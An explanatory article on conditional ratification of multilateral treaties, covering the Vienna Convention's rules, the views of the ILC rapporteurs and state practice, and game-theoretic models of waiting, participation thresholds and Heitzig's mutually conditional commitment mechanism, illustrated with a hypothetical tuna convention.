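# Signing without ratifying: conditional ratification in multilateral treaties

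## How a treaty becomes binding and how one state's consent can depend on another's

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement under international law among three or more states. Most bind a state in two stages. First, a representative signs the text, which endorses it but does not normally commit the state to its obligations. Later, the government ratifies the treaty by giving a formal document, the instrument of ratification, to the depositary, which is the state or international body that keeps the treaty's records. Decades can pass between signing and ratifying, and some states that sign never ratify.

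One reason for the delay is that governments watch each other. A state that accepts limits on its trade, industry or weapons before its rivals do may be put at a disadvantage. A government worried about this can state in its ratification that it takes effect only once certain other states have ratified, which is a conditional ratification in the strict sense. It can also withhold ratification without stating a condition, which is a waiting policy. Governments attached written conditions to their ratifications of the eight-hour day convention of 1919 and of agreements on the arms trade between the wars, while the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until every state on a list has ratified it. The treaties best known for written conditions remained without effect among the states that mattered most, even though such a condition should remove the risk of going first, since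 the state owes nothing until the others have joined.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how treaties come to bind states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted it over many years, and a series of its members, called special rapporteurs, wrote reports for the Commission. Two of them, Fitzmaurice (1956) in *Report on the Law of Treaties* and his successor Waldock (1962) in *First Report on the Law of Treaties*, directly addressed conditional ratification.

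### From adoption to entry into force

In a hypothetical example, forty states negotiate a convention that caps each state's yearly catch from a shared stock of tuna. The convention requires ratification and will enter into force ninety days after the twentieth state deposits its instrument of ratification. One of the forty states, Norland, has a medium-sized fleet, and another, Valmark, has the largest.

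The conference adopts the text, which settles the wording and little else. Norland has no duty to sign, even if its delegates voted for every article. Fitzmaurice stated explicitly that taking part in a negotiation creates no obligation to accept the result. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, however, the clauses on ratification, reservations, the depositary and entry into force apply from adoption, because states need them to bring the treaty into force.

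Norland then signs. Under Article 14, a state consents by ratification if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, or if the state signed subject to ratification or showed that it intended to. The tuna convention provides for ratification, so signing leaves Norland free to fish as before, within a limit that Article 18 sets. *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley 2007) describes this kind of signature as at most a sign that the executive finds the terms satisfactory. The paper is about the United States, but the point is general.

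In general, Norland can sign the convention and wait twenty years without putting it before its parliament, and it breaks no rule by doing so. Hersch Lauterpacht, an earlier rapporteur, thought that signatories had a duty to submit a treaty to the body competent to approve it, but Waldock found that states did not behave as if they had one. Governments had signed many treaties and never submitted them, and nobody had suggested that they were breaking international law. Waldock kept only a duty to consider ratification in good faith, and admitted that even this was "tenuous and imperfect". Submission is required only where a treaty or the constitution of an organisation says so, as the constitution of the International Labour Organization does.

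If the government wins the vote in parliament, Norland has still not ratified the treaty, although newspapers will probably report that it has. Fitzmaurice insisted, "in order to avoid serious confusions", that the parliamentary vote is a domestic act, which approves the treaty and empowers the executive to ratify it. Norland's government can now hold a completed instrument of ratification until Valmark acts, and its international position will be the same as on the day after signature.

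Depositing its ratification changes a state's position. If Norland's ratification is the twelfth, the convention is still not in force, so Norland need not yet respect the cap and cannot demand that the other eleven respect it. But both Fitzmaurice and Waldock held that a state could not withdraw its ratification before the convention entered into force. When the threshold is reached, the convention binds Norland without any further decision on its part, so by ratifying early Norland lets other governments determine when it becomes bound.

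The last step is entry into force. Article 24 lets the negotiating states decide how and when this happens. If they do not, the treaty enters into force only when all of them have consented to be bound. This is the highest possible participation threshold, so drafters who want an earlier start must write a lower one into the text. Even a lower threshold can take years to reach. The Vienna Convention itself needed thirty-five ratifications or accessions (an accession is the equivalent act by a state that did not sign), and it entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after the conference adopted it in May 1969.

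The tuna convention therefore binds twenty states ninety days after the twentieth deposit. Those twenty may or may not include Valmark, and a simple count does not ensure that they include the states with the large fleets.

### Duties in the meantime

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This duty, called the interim obligation, also binds a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, treats the obligation as customary law, which means it also applies to states outside the Vienna Convention.

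Commentators disagree about how much this duty requires. Some have claimed that a signatory must respect the treaty's core provisions, or even all its provisions. Bradley argues from the drafting history that the duty rules out only conduct that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. On his reading, Norland could go on catching tuna at its old rate, but it could not send out every boat it has and destroy the stock, because the convention would then have nothing left to protect. The examples the drafters discussed were similarly drastic, such as a state building fortifications in a zone it had just agreed to demilitarise. Rydberg also sets a high threshold for violating Article 18, and reports that no court or tribunal has ever found a violation.

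The words "unduly delayed" matter to any state that ratifies early and then waits for others, but the Convention does not set a number of years. In the rapporteurs' drafts, the duties of both signatories and ratifying states had some time limit. Waldock, for example, had the signatory's duty last for "a reasonable period" if the state announced no decision. The final text limits only the duty of states that have ratified. Read literally, it produces an odd result. If Valmark blocks the tuna convention for fifteen years, Norland, which ratified, can argue that the delay has released it from its duty, while Valmark, which only signed, must say openly that it will not join in order to be released.

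States that want more protection than this can use Article 25, which lets them agree, in the treaty or separately, to apply all or part of it provisionally before it enters into force. Rydberg regards a provisionally applied treaty as binding and enforceable while the arrangement lasts. The handbooks of the United Nations Treaty Section put more emphasis on the fact that provisional application is voluntary and that, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end it at any time by notifying the depositary. The two descriptions are compatible, since a state can be bound until it ends the arrangement. Russia, for example, signed the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, in 1994 and applied it provisionally until October 2009, after giving notice that it would not become a party.

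Provisional application would give Norland tolerable protection against the risk of going first. It could apply the cap together with its neighbours and stop if Valmark never followed. Under the ordinary rule in Article 25, however, to stop it would have to declare that it will not become a party, which is awkward for a government that still hopes to join. Provisional application is also uncommon. According to a report reproduced by the United Nations, it accounts for about 3 per cent of the treaties registered since 1945.

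### Four ways in which consent can depend on others

Norland wants the convention but does not want to cap its catch while Valmark fishes freely. The law or Norland's own policy can tie its consent to Valmark's in four ways.

A state that wants its commitment to depend on Valmark's has four options. It can deposit an instrument stating that its ratification takes effect only once Valmark has ratified. It can persuade the conference to write the dependence into the treaty through a participation threshold, which may require a certain number of states, a certain share of the catch, or Valmark by name. It can adopt a policy of waiting and deposit nothing. Or it can ratify with a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for itself, and limit its duties to relations with states that are also bound.

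| Form | Who decides that the condition is met | Can the state lift it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the instrument of ratification | The depositary's list of ratifications settles it if the condition names states; a vaguer condition needs interpretation | Yes, by telling the depositary that it drops the condition |
| Participation threshold in the treaty | The depositary, who counts ratifications under the rule in the text | No; the other states would have to agree to change the rule |
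| Unwritten waiting policy | The waiting government alone | Yes, by depositing, once it has any approval it needs at home |
| Reservation limiting duties to states also bound | Nobody needs to decide; it applies country by country according to the list of parties | Yes, by withdrawing the reservation |

The wording of a condition determines how much states can dispute whether it has been met. In *Washington Hours Convention*, from Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, the Minister of Labour lists three states that had ratified the eight-hour day convention conditionally. Austria and Italy had named the states they were waiting for, while Latvia was waiting for three of the countries "of chief industrial importance", so someone first had to establish which countries belonged to that group.

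Unlike the other three, a threshold restricts every state at once. If the tuna convention requires Valmark's ratification by name, nineteen willing governments cannot bring it into force without Valmark, though they can apply it provisionally or negotiate a new agreement among themselves. The rule protects each of them from being bound before Valmark is, but it also gives Valmark a veto. A condition in Norland's own instrument protects Norland and leaves the other states free to proceed.

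A government keeps the most freedom when it merely has a policy of waiting for another state to ratify, but other states then have the least information about what it will do. Norland can announce that it is waiting for Valmark and then, after Valmark ratifies, say that it is waiting for another state, because it has signed nothing that prevents this. If Norland instead ratifies on the written condition that Valmark also ratifies, its ratification takes effect once Valmark does so, without any new decision, even if Norland's government has changed its mind in the meantime.

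The reservation resembles a condition, but Norland becomes a party straight away and limits only the range of states to which it owes its duties. France used this form when it ratified the Geneva protocol of 1925 against gas warfare, accepting the ban only towards states that were also parties. This works for gas because an army uses it against a particular enemy. It works badly for a cap on tuna catches because Norland has one fleet and there is one stock, so Norland cannot keep to the cap towards Denmark while exceeding it towards Valmark. When a duty cannot be divided between states, a reservation gives Norland real protection only if it suspends the cap altogether until Valmark joins, and such a reservation is hard to distinguish from a conditional ratification.

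### What the rapporteurs and depositary practice make of conditions

Both rapporteurs rejected conditional ratification. In his draft code, Fitzmaurice wrote, "Ratification must be unconditional", and his example of a conditional ratification was one that depends on other states depositing theirs.

The first of his two objections concerns counting. Suppose the depositary of the tuna convention holds fifteen ordinary ratifications and five that depend on Valmark. If it counts twenty, the convention enters into force with only fifteen states bound by it, which is not what the negotiators agreed. If it counts fifteen, the convention's entry into force depends on an event that the convention does not mention. The difficulty is real, but a sentence in the final clauses specifying which instruments count would remove it.

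His second objection was that if every ratifying state made such a condition, no ratification would have any effect. Whether this follows depends on the drafting. Suppose Norland's ratification takes effect "once Valmark has deposited its instrument", and Valmark's takes effect once Norland has deposited its own. When both instruments are with the depositary, both conditions are met and both states have ratified. If Norland's condition is instead "once Valmark is bound", and Valmark's is likewise that Norland is bound, each state must wait for the other and neither ratification ever takes effect. The objection applies only to the second wording, so it does not show that conditional ratification is unworkable as such.

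States had been ratifying treaties conditionally for decades when Fitzmaurice remarked in a footnote that he had merely heard the idea suggested. A second ministerial answer in Hansard lists five states, Austria, France, Italy, Latvia and Spain, that had ratified the eight-hour day convention on condition that ratification would not take effect until certain other powers had ratified. The minister listed them separately from the nine states that were obliged to apply the convention, so she evidently took the conditions at face value, as suspending the ratification.

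Waldock kept the prohibition six years later and gave a more legal reason for it. An instrument of ratification must contain a definitive consent, and consent that depends on a future event is not definitive. Like Fitzmaurice, he proposed to treat any condition in the instrument as a reservation and to judge its validity by the rules for reservations. A condition like Norland's fits poorly in that category, because a reservation alters certain provisions for a state that has become a party, whereas Norland's condition keeps it from becoming a party yet.

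Whether a condition counts as a reservation still has practical consequences. A state can ordinarily withdraw a reservation without other states' consent, which supports the view that Norland could drop its condition alone. Other states can object to a reservation, and some treaties forbid reservations entirely. According to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999), the Secretary-General would have to refuse an instrument that includes a prohibited reservation. If a condition counts as a reservation, the depositary would therefore have to refuse a conditional ratification of such a treaty.

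That last step, however, rests on the rapporteurs' classification, which never became law. The Vienna Convention contains neither the rule that ratification must be unconditional nor the rule that conditions are reservations. The remaining evidence is the opinion of two very experienced treaty lawyers and, against it, some acts of governments between the wars. The safest reading is that a conditional ratification is legally uncertain when the treaty does not address it. A treaty that expressly allows such instruments and specifies how the depositary should count them should raise no difficulty, because Article 24 leaves entry into force to the negotiating states. Fitzmaurice himself accepted that one could sum up treaty law as "anything can be done that the parties agree upon".

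### How to recognise real waiting

Non-ratification alone does not show why a state has held back, and waiting for other states is only one possible reason. Bradley discusses several for the United States, which left more than 400 treaties signed but unratified between 1776 and 1976.

A signed treaty may go unratified because the legislature is hostile. The Senate has voted down a few treaties, including the Treaty of Versailles and the test ban treaty, but more often a president who expects to lose does not submit the treaty. The Clinton administration, for example, signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and never sent it to the Senate. The government may also change before ratification. President Carter signed SALT II, an agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear arms, in 1979, and by 1982 the Reagan administration was calling it dead. In other cases, the signature may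 have served another purpose from the start. When President Clinton signed the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court, in his last weeks in office, he spoke of its "significant flaws" and argued that signing would let the United States influence how the court developed. Some treaties are ratified only after a long delay. The United States signed the gas protocol in 1925, the year it was adopted, and ratified it in 1975.

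None of these accounts depends on whether another state had ratified. To distinguish them from real waiting, it helps to ask whether the government named the state, or the definable group of states, whose ratification it was waiting for, and whether it acted once that state or group had ratified.

A state has to name the state it is waiting for before that state ratifies. After the event, almost any sequence of ratifications can look like a chain in which each state waited for the one before, when their parliaments may simply have been working at different speeds. The waiting state then has to act, with a fair allowance for its own procedures, so a deposit eighteen months after the awaited one can still count where parliament has to vote. If Norland names Valmark, Valmark ratifies, and five years later Norland has done nothing, then either Valmark was an excuse or there was a second obstacle.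 A written condition is better evidence than a minister's speech because it almost settles both points by itself, identifying the awaited states and taking effect without a further decision.

Speeches also need careful reading because, as Bradley points out, an administration addresses foreign governments and a domestic public at once, and may prefer to stay vague. The Bush administration repeatedly said it would not take part in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, yet it never sent a formal notice like the one it had sent about the International Criminal Court. Saying "We are waiting for the others" can likewise be a vague way to refuse without offending the treaty's supporters at home.

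The test cannot answer the second question if the awaited state never ratifies. Norland may have sincerely intended to ratify if Valmark did, or it may have been relieved that it never had to follow through, and the record will look the same in both cases. These are also the cases in which the treaty fails, so there is least evidence about the effects of waiting where waiting may have done the most damage.

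## Game theory: when waiting for others makes sense

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It helps distinguish governments that have good reason to wait for others from governments that would stay out whatever the others did.

To simplify the tuna example, suppose that only Norland and Valmark fish the stock, and that the convention binds each state as soon as it ratifies. If both ratify, the stock recovers and each gains 5. If only Norland ratifies, it loses 3 because its boats stay in port while Valmark's go out. Valmark gains 3 because the stock is a little healthier and its catch has no cap. If neither ratifies, each gets 0. The same numbers apply with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning works for any numbers in the same order.

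### How sure a state has to be

Norland would ratify if it knew that Valmark would, because 5 is more than 3, and would stay out if it knew that Valmark would not, because 0 is better than −3. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does but loses by cooperating alone.

Norland usually does not know. Let *p* be the probability, in its government's judgement, that Valmark will ratify. Norland can then expect the following:

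- from ratifying, 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is 8*p* − 3
- from staying out, 3*p*

Ratifying is better when 8*p* − 3 is greater than 3*p*, or when *p* is above 0.6. A government that sincerely wants the treaty but thinks Valmark has a 50% chance of ratifying is therefore right to wait. If Valmark's government thinks the same about Norland, neither ratifies, although both would be better off if both did. Both staying out is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both ratifying is another, and the payoffs alone do not determine which of the two will occur.

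How confident a state must be that others will ratify depends heavily on what it would lose by going first. If Norland would lose only 1 by ratifying alone, it would need a probability of one third. If it would lose 8, it would need 0.8. Provisional application helps because a state can end it by notice and so bear the loss for less time.

Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, recalls an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about why promises to cooperate, such as a promise to ratify, should have no effect in games of this kind. Norland gains from Valmark's ratification whether or not Norland itself intends to ratify, so it has a reason to promise in either case, and Valmark learns nothing from the promise. Oechssler adds that talk has helped people cooperate in experiments, at least where the players' positions were symmetric. In theory,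 though, a signature that is easy to give and commits a state to little has the same weakness as a promise.

Now suppose a country gains 7 instead of 3 by staying out while the other ratifies, perhaps because its fleet could sell tuna at a much higher price once the other's catch was capped. If Valmark ratifies, Norland gets 7 by staying out and 5 by ratifying. If Valmark does not, Norland gets 0 by staying out and −3 by ratifying. Norland does better by staying out in both cases, so *p* no longer matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is that neither ratifies, even though each would get 5 instead of 0 if both did.

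In the second game, Norland would stay out even if Valmark ratified, so it is not really waiting for Valmark. An observer would have trouble telling this game from the first, because in both games neither state ratifies and each government can say that it is waiting for the other. The games differ only in the payoff from staying out after the other state has ratified, and nobody sees whether a state would do so until one has ratified first.

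### What a condition changes

Suppose each state has a third option, which is to deposit a ratification that takes effect once the other state has deposited its own. The table gives Norland's payoff for each combination.

| Norland's choice | Valmark ratifies unconditionally | Valmark ratifies conditionally | Valmark stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratify unconditionally | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| Ratify conditionally | 5 | 5 | 0 |
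| Stay out | 3 in the assurance game, 7 in the prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, the conditional instrument is never worse than staying out. It gives Norland 5 instead of 3 if Valmark ratifies unconditionally, 5 instead of 0 if Valmark ratifies conditionally, and 0 either way if Valmark stays out. Norland therefore no longer needs to be 60 per cent sure that Valmark will ratify.

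However, both countries staying out is still an equilibrium, because a conditional instrument gains Norland nothing if Valmark does not respond. Even a small loss can then deter Norland from depositing one. Suppose that getting the instrument through parliament reduces Norland's payoff by 0.5, and that Valmark will either deposit a similar instrument or stay out. Depositing is then worthwhile for Norland only if the probability that Valmark will deposit is above 0.1. That is far less than 0.6, but a government that expects its rival to stay out will still not deposit an instrument.

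In the prisoner's dilemma, Norland benefits from ratifying conditionally only if Valmark's ratification is conditional too. If Valmark ratifies unconditionally, Norland does better by staying out, which gives it 7. If Valmark's ratification depends on Norland's, Norland gets 0 by staying out and 5 by ratifying. Each state can see that the other has no reason to ratify unconditionally, since the second row of the table is never worse than the first. Once both expect this, neither can expect to get 7 by staying out, and ratifying conditionally is at least as good as staying out.

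Whether a government should lead by example therefore depends on which game it is in. Norland's unconditional ratification makes Valmark want to ratify in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it lets Valmark get the payoff of 7 without ratifying, which removes any reason Valmark had to follow. A government that does not know which game it is in should prefer the conditional instrument.

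### Why conditions can still fail

This reasoning assumes that both states gain from the treaty, that neither can bargain over its ratification, that both comply after ratifying, and that governments' stated aims are their real ones.

Valmark may prefer no treaty. If the cap is so burdensome that Valmark's payoff from joint ratification is −1, it will stay out, and Norland's condition will never be met. The condition protects Norland from going first, but it does not produce a treaty. If other states also make their ratification conditional on Valmark's, or the treaty names Valmark as a required party, Valmark's refusal is enough to keep all of them from being bound.

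A state that wants the treaty may also delay ratifying to get better terms. It can demand concessions if it is pivotal, meaning that the treaty cannot start or achieve its purpose without it. If Norland would lose its gain of 5 without Valmark, it should be willing to give up part of that gain, for example by granting Valmark a larger quota. *Advances in Negotiation Theory* (Carraro, Marchiori and Sgobbi, 2005) reviews the theory of such bargaining. In the standard two-player model, developed by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the players take turns proposing how to divide a gain that loses value with each round of delay. A player gets a larger share if it is more patient. Suppose Valmark and Norland are dividing a gain of 10, and Valmark makes the first offer. A benefit delayed by one round keeps 90 per cent of its value for Valmark but only 80 per cent for Norland. Valmark then gets about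 7.1, but it would get about 3.6 if the two percentages were swapped.

The two players in that model know each other's patience, so they agree at once and delay remains only a threat. Carraro, Marchiori and Sgobbi report that when three players must all agree and are patient enough, any division of the gain can be an equilibrium, and so can a late agreement. Uncertainty can also delay agreement between two players, because one may bluff about how long it can hold out. A rule that requires every named state to ratify likewise gives each state a veto. Economists have found that agreement becomes predictable again if a player who is satisfied with an offer can take its share and leave. A fishing state cannot do this when its share is a recovered stock, because the recovery depends on the other states.

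Conditions also do not prevent cheating after the treaty enters into force. In the prisoner's dilemma, Norland can still gain 7 instead of 5 by secretly exceeding the cap, which leaves Valmark with −3. If Valmark intends to comply and thinks that Norland will cheat with probability *q*, ratifying brings it 5 − 8*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 0.625. Valmark would then rather have no treaty, even if both ratified on the same day. The problem is smaller in the assurance game, because a state that expects the other to comply gains nothing by cheating. A condition removes the danger of ratifying alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma the treaty also needs inspection and some penalty to deter cheating.

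Finally, each government may use the other's absence as an excuse. Suppose that neither wants the treaty, which would bring each of them −1, but that voters like it and an open refusal would bring a government −2. A government avoids both losses by saying "we will ratify when they do", so both can say it for years. If Norland deposited a written condition, Valmark would lose its excuse and would have to choose between −1 and −2. It would ratify, and Norland would be bound by a treaty it never wanted. Both governments therefore have good reason not to put their conditions in writing. A government could still safely write a condition naming a state it was sure would never ratify. This possibility makes a written condition weaker evidence of sincerity, and it means that the choice of named state matters as much as whether the condition is written.

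### Conditions that refer to each other

If Norland and Valmark each ratify on condition that the other is already bound, the two instruments are logically consistent with two outcomes: neither state is bound and neither condition is met, or both states are bound and both conditions are met. Fitzmaurice worried that such states would wait for ever, but the instruments don't determine which outcome holds. Counting deposits instead of effective ratifications removes the ambiguity.

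With three states, this simple rule can fail in another way. Suppose Norland's ratification takes effect once Valmark has deposited its own, and Valmark's takes effect once both Norland and a third state, Ostland, have deposited theirs. If Valmark and Norland deposit but Ostland does not, Norland is bound and Valmark is not. Norland then has to cap its catch alone, which it wanted to avoid.

A depositary could prevent this with a slightly longer procedure. Each condition would refer to the states that are bound, and the depositary would start by provisionally treating every state that has deposited a ratification as bound. It would then remove any state whose condition the list does not meet, and repeat the check until no more states drop out. In the example, it would remove Valmark first because Ostland has not deposited, then Norland because Valmark is off the list. Once Ostland deposits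 an unconditional ratification, all three are bound. If instead only Norland and Valmark deposit, and each requires only that the other be bound, both stay on the list and are bound. The procedure always selects the largest group that meets all its members' conditions, as long as every condition becomes easier to meet when more states join.

Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, uses the same principle, and applies it to a real negotiation with a circle in it. At their 1978 summit in Bonn, seven large economies agreed on a package of economic concessions after long preparation. Heitzig shows that eight separate commitments would have produced the same package:

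- The United States would reduce oil imports and free its oil price if France cut tariffs.
- France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth.
- Germany would stimulate growth if the United Kingdom cut tariffs.
- The United Kingdom would cut tariffs if Japan increased its growth and reduced its trade surplus.
- Japan would increase its growth if Canada did.
- Canada would increase its growth if the United States took its steps on oil and also reduced inflation and currency fluctuations.
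- The United States would reduce inflation and currency fluctuations in any case.
- Japan would reduce its trade surplus in any case.

The first six commitments form a closed circle of conditions, so if each government waited for its condition to be met, only the two unconditional promises would take effect. All eight would take effect under a rule that selects the largest consistent set of commitments. Heitzig thinks it plausible that no government could have gained by dropping out alone, since that would have left only the two unconditional promises, but he had no figures for what each concession was worth. The leaders reached the package by negotiating, so the case shows how the rule would work on a realistic set of interdependent demands, but not that governments would accept it.

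### When states choose the threshold themselves

Economists call a participation threshold a minimum participation rule. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) write in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* that a threshold can turn a public-good game with a bad equilibrium into a coordination game with better ones. A public good, such as a healthy fish stock, benefits everyone whether or not they contributed.

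It is less obvious why states would agree to such a rule when each of them would like the others to do the work. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2004), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, studied this with a model in three stages:

1. The countries set the minimum number of members that the treaty needs to enter into force.
2. Each country decides whether to sign.
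3. Each country makes its substantive decisions, such as how much to pollute.

The countries in the model act in their own interest, no outside authority can force them to join, and each knows from the start that it will be tempted to free-ride, enjoying the benefits without contributing. The model treats signing and ratifying as a single decision. Working back from the last stage, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice found that the countries set a threshold that constrains them, and that some but not all countries join the treaty. All countries often agree on the threshold, including some that do not intend to sign.

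In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) analyze a simpler special case with identical players. The arithmetic shows why even states that end up outside a treaty may have voted for its threshold. Suppose ten identical fishing states are negotiating. A state that caps its catch loses 4 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone gets 1 − 4 = −3. If *s* states act, each of them gets *s* − 4 and each outsider gets *s*. A treaty therefore needs at least four members for them to break even, and with all ten, each gets 6.

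In a ten-member treaty with no membership threshold, a member that leaves raises its payoff from 6 to 9, so the treaty unravels. If the threshold is ten, any departure ends the treaty and cuts the departing member's payoff from 6 to 0, so every member has reason to stay.

When the states vote on the threshold, they do not know which of them will join. McEvoy and colleagues assume that each expects to have the same chance of becoming a member, so with a threshold of *s* each expects a payoff of *s* × (1 − 4/10), or 0.6*s*. The expected payoff is 2.4 with a threshold of four and 6 with a threshold of ten, so all ten states vote for ten.

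Now suppose that five states' caps are enough for the stock to recover fully, so further caps add nothing. When the states vote on a threshold, none knows whether it will be a member or an outsider. A threshold of five gives each state an expected payoff of 3, while a threshold of ten gives it only 1, so all vote for five. When the treaty forms, its five members get 1 each and the five outsiders get 5 each.

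This reassuring picture has two gaps. One is that no treaty is still an equilibrium in the joining stage. If the threshold is ten and nobody else joins, Norland achieves nothing by joining. McEvoy and colleagues set this outcome aside by counting only equilibria in which every player would be strictly worse off by changing its choice. That is a reasonable way to get a single prediction, but it excludes the outcome in which everybody waits.

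The other gap concerns fairness. McEvoy and colleagues also considered players who dislike earning less than others. In the treaty of five, each member earns 4 less than each outsider. Under their formula, a member who gives that difference a weight above 0.45 would prefer no treaty to one that lets outsiders free-ride. Such players can block an efficient threshold or push for a higher one, and McEvoy and colleagues observed similar behaviour in the laboratory.

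Models with identical states also leave out the problem of an unwilling state. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) let states differ and find that requiring all of them to join would be efficient. In *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, Kohnz (2006) shows when requiring every state to ratify is a mistake. In her model, the states agree on a quota before they know what the treaty will cost them. Each state then learns whether its own cost is low or high, but not what the others' costs are, and decides whether to ratify. She assumes that every state that ratifies complies.

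If even the high-cost states would gain from a treaty that included everyone, Kohnz finds that the best quota is 100 per cent, provided the threat of collapse is serious enough to make them join. In the fishing example, each state gains 10 when all ten act, so this applies when every state's cost is below 10. A state with a cost of 12 would lose 2 even if everyone joined, so no quota will persuade it to ratify. A quota of 100 per cent would then keep the treaty from entering into force, even though the other nine could have used it. When all states decide at the same time, Kohnz finds that the best quota in this case is the smallest that still makes ratifying worthwhile for the low-cost states. If their costs are 4, the treaty needs at least five members to leave them better off, and the quota probably has to be higher, since each state must allow for the chance that the treaty would have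 started without it.

Requiring every state to ratify gives the strongest incentive to do so if all states can gain from the treaty, but it guarantees failure if one cannot. The choice between a high and a low threshold therefore depends on whether any state would refuse in all circumstances, which is hard to know when the conference drafts the final clauses.

Kohnz also compared simultaneous with sequential ratification. When some states are certain to refuse, the total expected gain is lower if ratification is sequential, because what states learn from earlier decisions can lead even low-cost states to hold back. For example, a state that sees the threshold already met can avoid its cost of 4 by staying out. Real ratification is sequential and public, so governments can end up with less than if they decided without seeing each other's choices.

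*Sign, then Ratify*, a game-theoretic study of environmental treaties, instead finds that a threshold has no effect at the ratification stage, because a state always does better to refuse to sign than to sign and then refuse to ratify. The threshold matters earlier, during negotiation, when a leading group can use it to signal commitment and attract more signatories. The first claim fits poorly with the record of the United States, which has signed treaties such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child but never ratified them. Signing evidently brings governments some benefit, or has fewer drawbacks than the model assumes.

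### The Conditional Commitment Mechanism

A threshold imposes the same condition on every state. Heitzig's proposal, the Conditional Commitment Mechanism, lets each state write its own condition and choose how much it will do in return. He modeled it on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. Each state passes its own law, and the laws take effect only when enough states have passed one.

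In the mechanism, each country submits a rule that sets the most it will contribute for every combination of contributions by the others. This maximum may not fall when others contribute more. If *a*ᵢ is country *i*'s contribution and *c*ᵢ is its rule, a set of contributions is feasible when *a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(contributions of the others) for every country. The mechanism selects the largest feasible set, and Heitzig proves that one always exists. This extends the depositary's procedure above from yes-or-no decisions to amounts.

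*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes how national laws could make countries' commitments conditional on each other without a treaty. Country A passes a law offering to cut one billion tonnes of carbon for every two billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 billion if the world total reaches at least 30 billion. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 billion add up to 34 billion, which satisfies all four laws, so they become binding at once. If D's parliament had rejected its law, the total could have reached only 26 billion, and none of the other three countries would have had to cut anything. Commitments with a sharp cut-off can therefore collapse when one participant is missing, as they can with a high threshold.

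In theory, the mechanism has attractive properties. Heitzig proves that its strong equilibria, in which no group of countries can all gain by changing their commitments together, correspond exactly to the core. An outcome is in the core if no group could do better by leaving and cooperating only among themselves. Every such outcome is also efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for everyone.

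The result is much weaker if countries can only change their commitments one at a time. Any outcome that leaves each country at least as well off as no cooperation can then be an equilibrium, including no cooperation itself. The mechanism makes the good outcomes stable but does not ensure that countries reach them.

Heitzig tested whether they would, using a simulation of three countries with different climate damages and emission-reduction costs. The countries start with no conditional offers. Each year, one of them looks at the others' offers, picks the outcome it likes best, and makes a counteroffer that would leave it no worse off than that. All but very few of the 100 thirty-year runs had come close to the core by the end.

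The three countries could gain more in total than they do in the core. The greatest gain would require the country that suffers least from climate change to raise its cuts from 2 to 9 units, because it can make them cheaply. On Heitzig's figures, its welfare would then fall from 5.5 to 0, so it would need compensation, which this version of the game does not include.

A faster version of the learning process reaches the core after each country has made a single offer. In this version, every country has to offer as much as it can without falling below the welfare of its preferred outcome. Heitzig himself doubts that this is realistic because of the hold-out problem: a country that moves early would later see that it could have got more by offering less.

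A test by Heitzig and colleagues in 2023 gave a less favourable result. They used software agents that learned by trial and error, using a program supplied by the organisers of a research competition. In the simplest case, two identical countries each chose what share of their emissions to cut. Without an agreement, each would cut 30 per cent, for a combined payoff of 1.442. The best result was 1.496, with each cutting 60 per cent, and they could have reached it if both had offered to cut 60 per cent on condition that the average was 60 per cent. The agents reached about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two payoffs. Heitzig and colleagues also ran a larger simulation of the world economy, but the results were so inconclusive that they chose not to use them as evidence.

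They blame the learning program more than the mechanism, partly because an agent that switches from a bad offer to a good one gains nothing until the other agent has learned to accept it. Trial and error therefore gives the first agent little reason to keep making the good offer. A government that deposits a conditional ratification and gets no response is in a similar position. Rational players who understood the game would not need trial and error, but the simulation suggests that a rule needs more than a good equilibrium to work.

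The simulations also assumed full compliance. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that courts could enforce the national laws, and that monitoring and sanctions might be necessary where those laws are only weakly binding. They admit that early leaders are at a disadvantage, because a country that has already acted unconditionally has less left to offer.

Oechssler's more recent and still preliminary version is meant to make the good outcome easier to find. Each player submits two conditional offers in every round, one to keep what the players have already achieved and one to improve on it. With only one offer, a player would have to risk the existing agreement to improve it. Oechssler proves that repeated play leads to an efficient outcome if players respond to the latest round in a fairly short-sighted way and avoid offers that others could exploit. In a single round, nobody cooperating is still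 an equilibrium.

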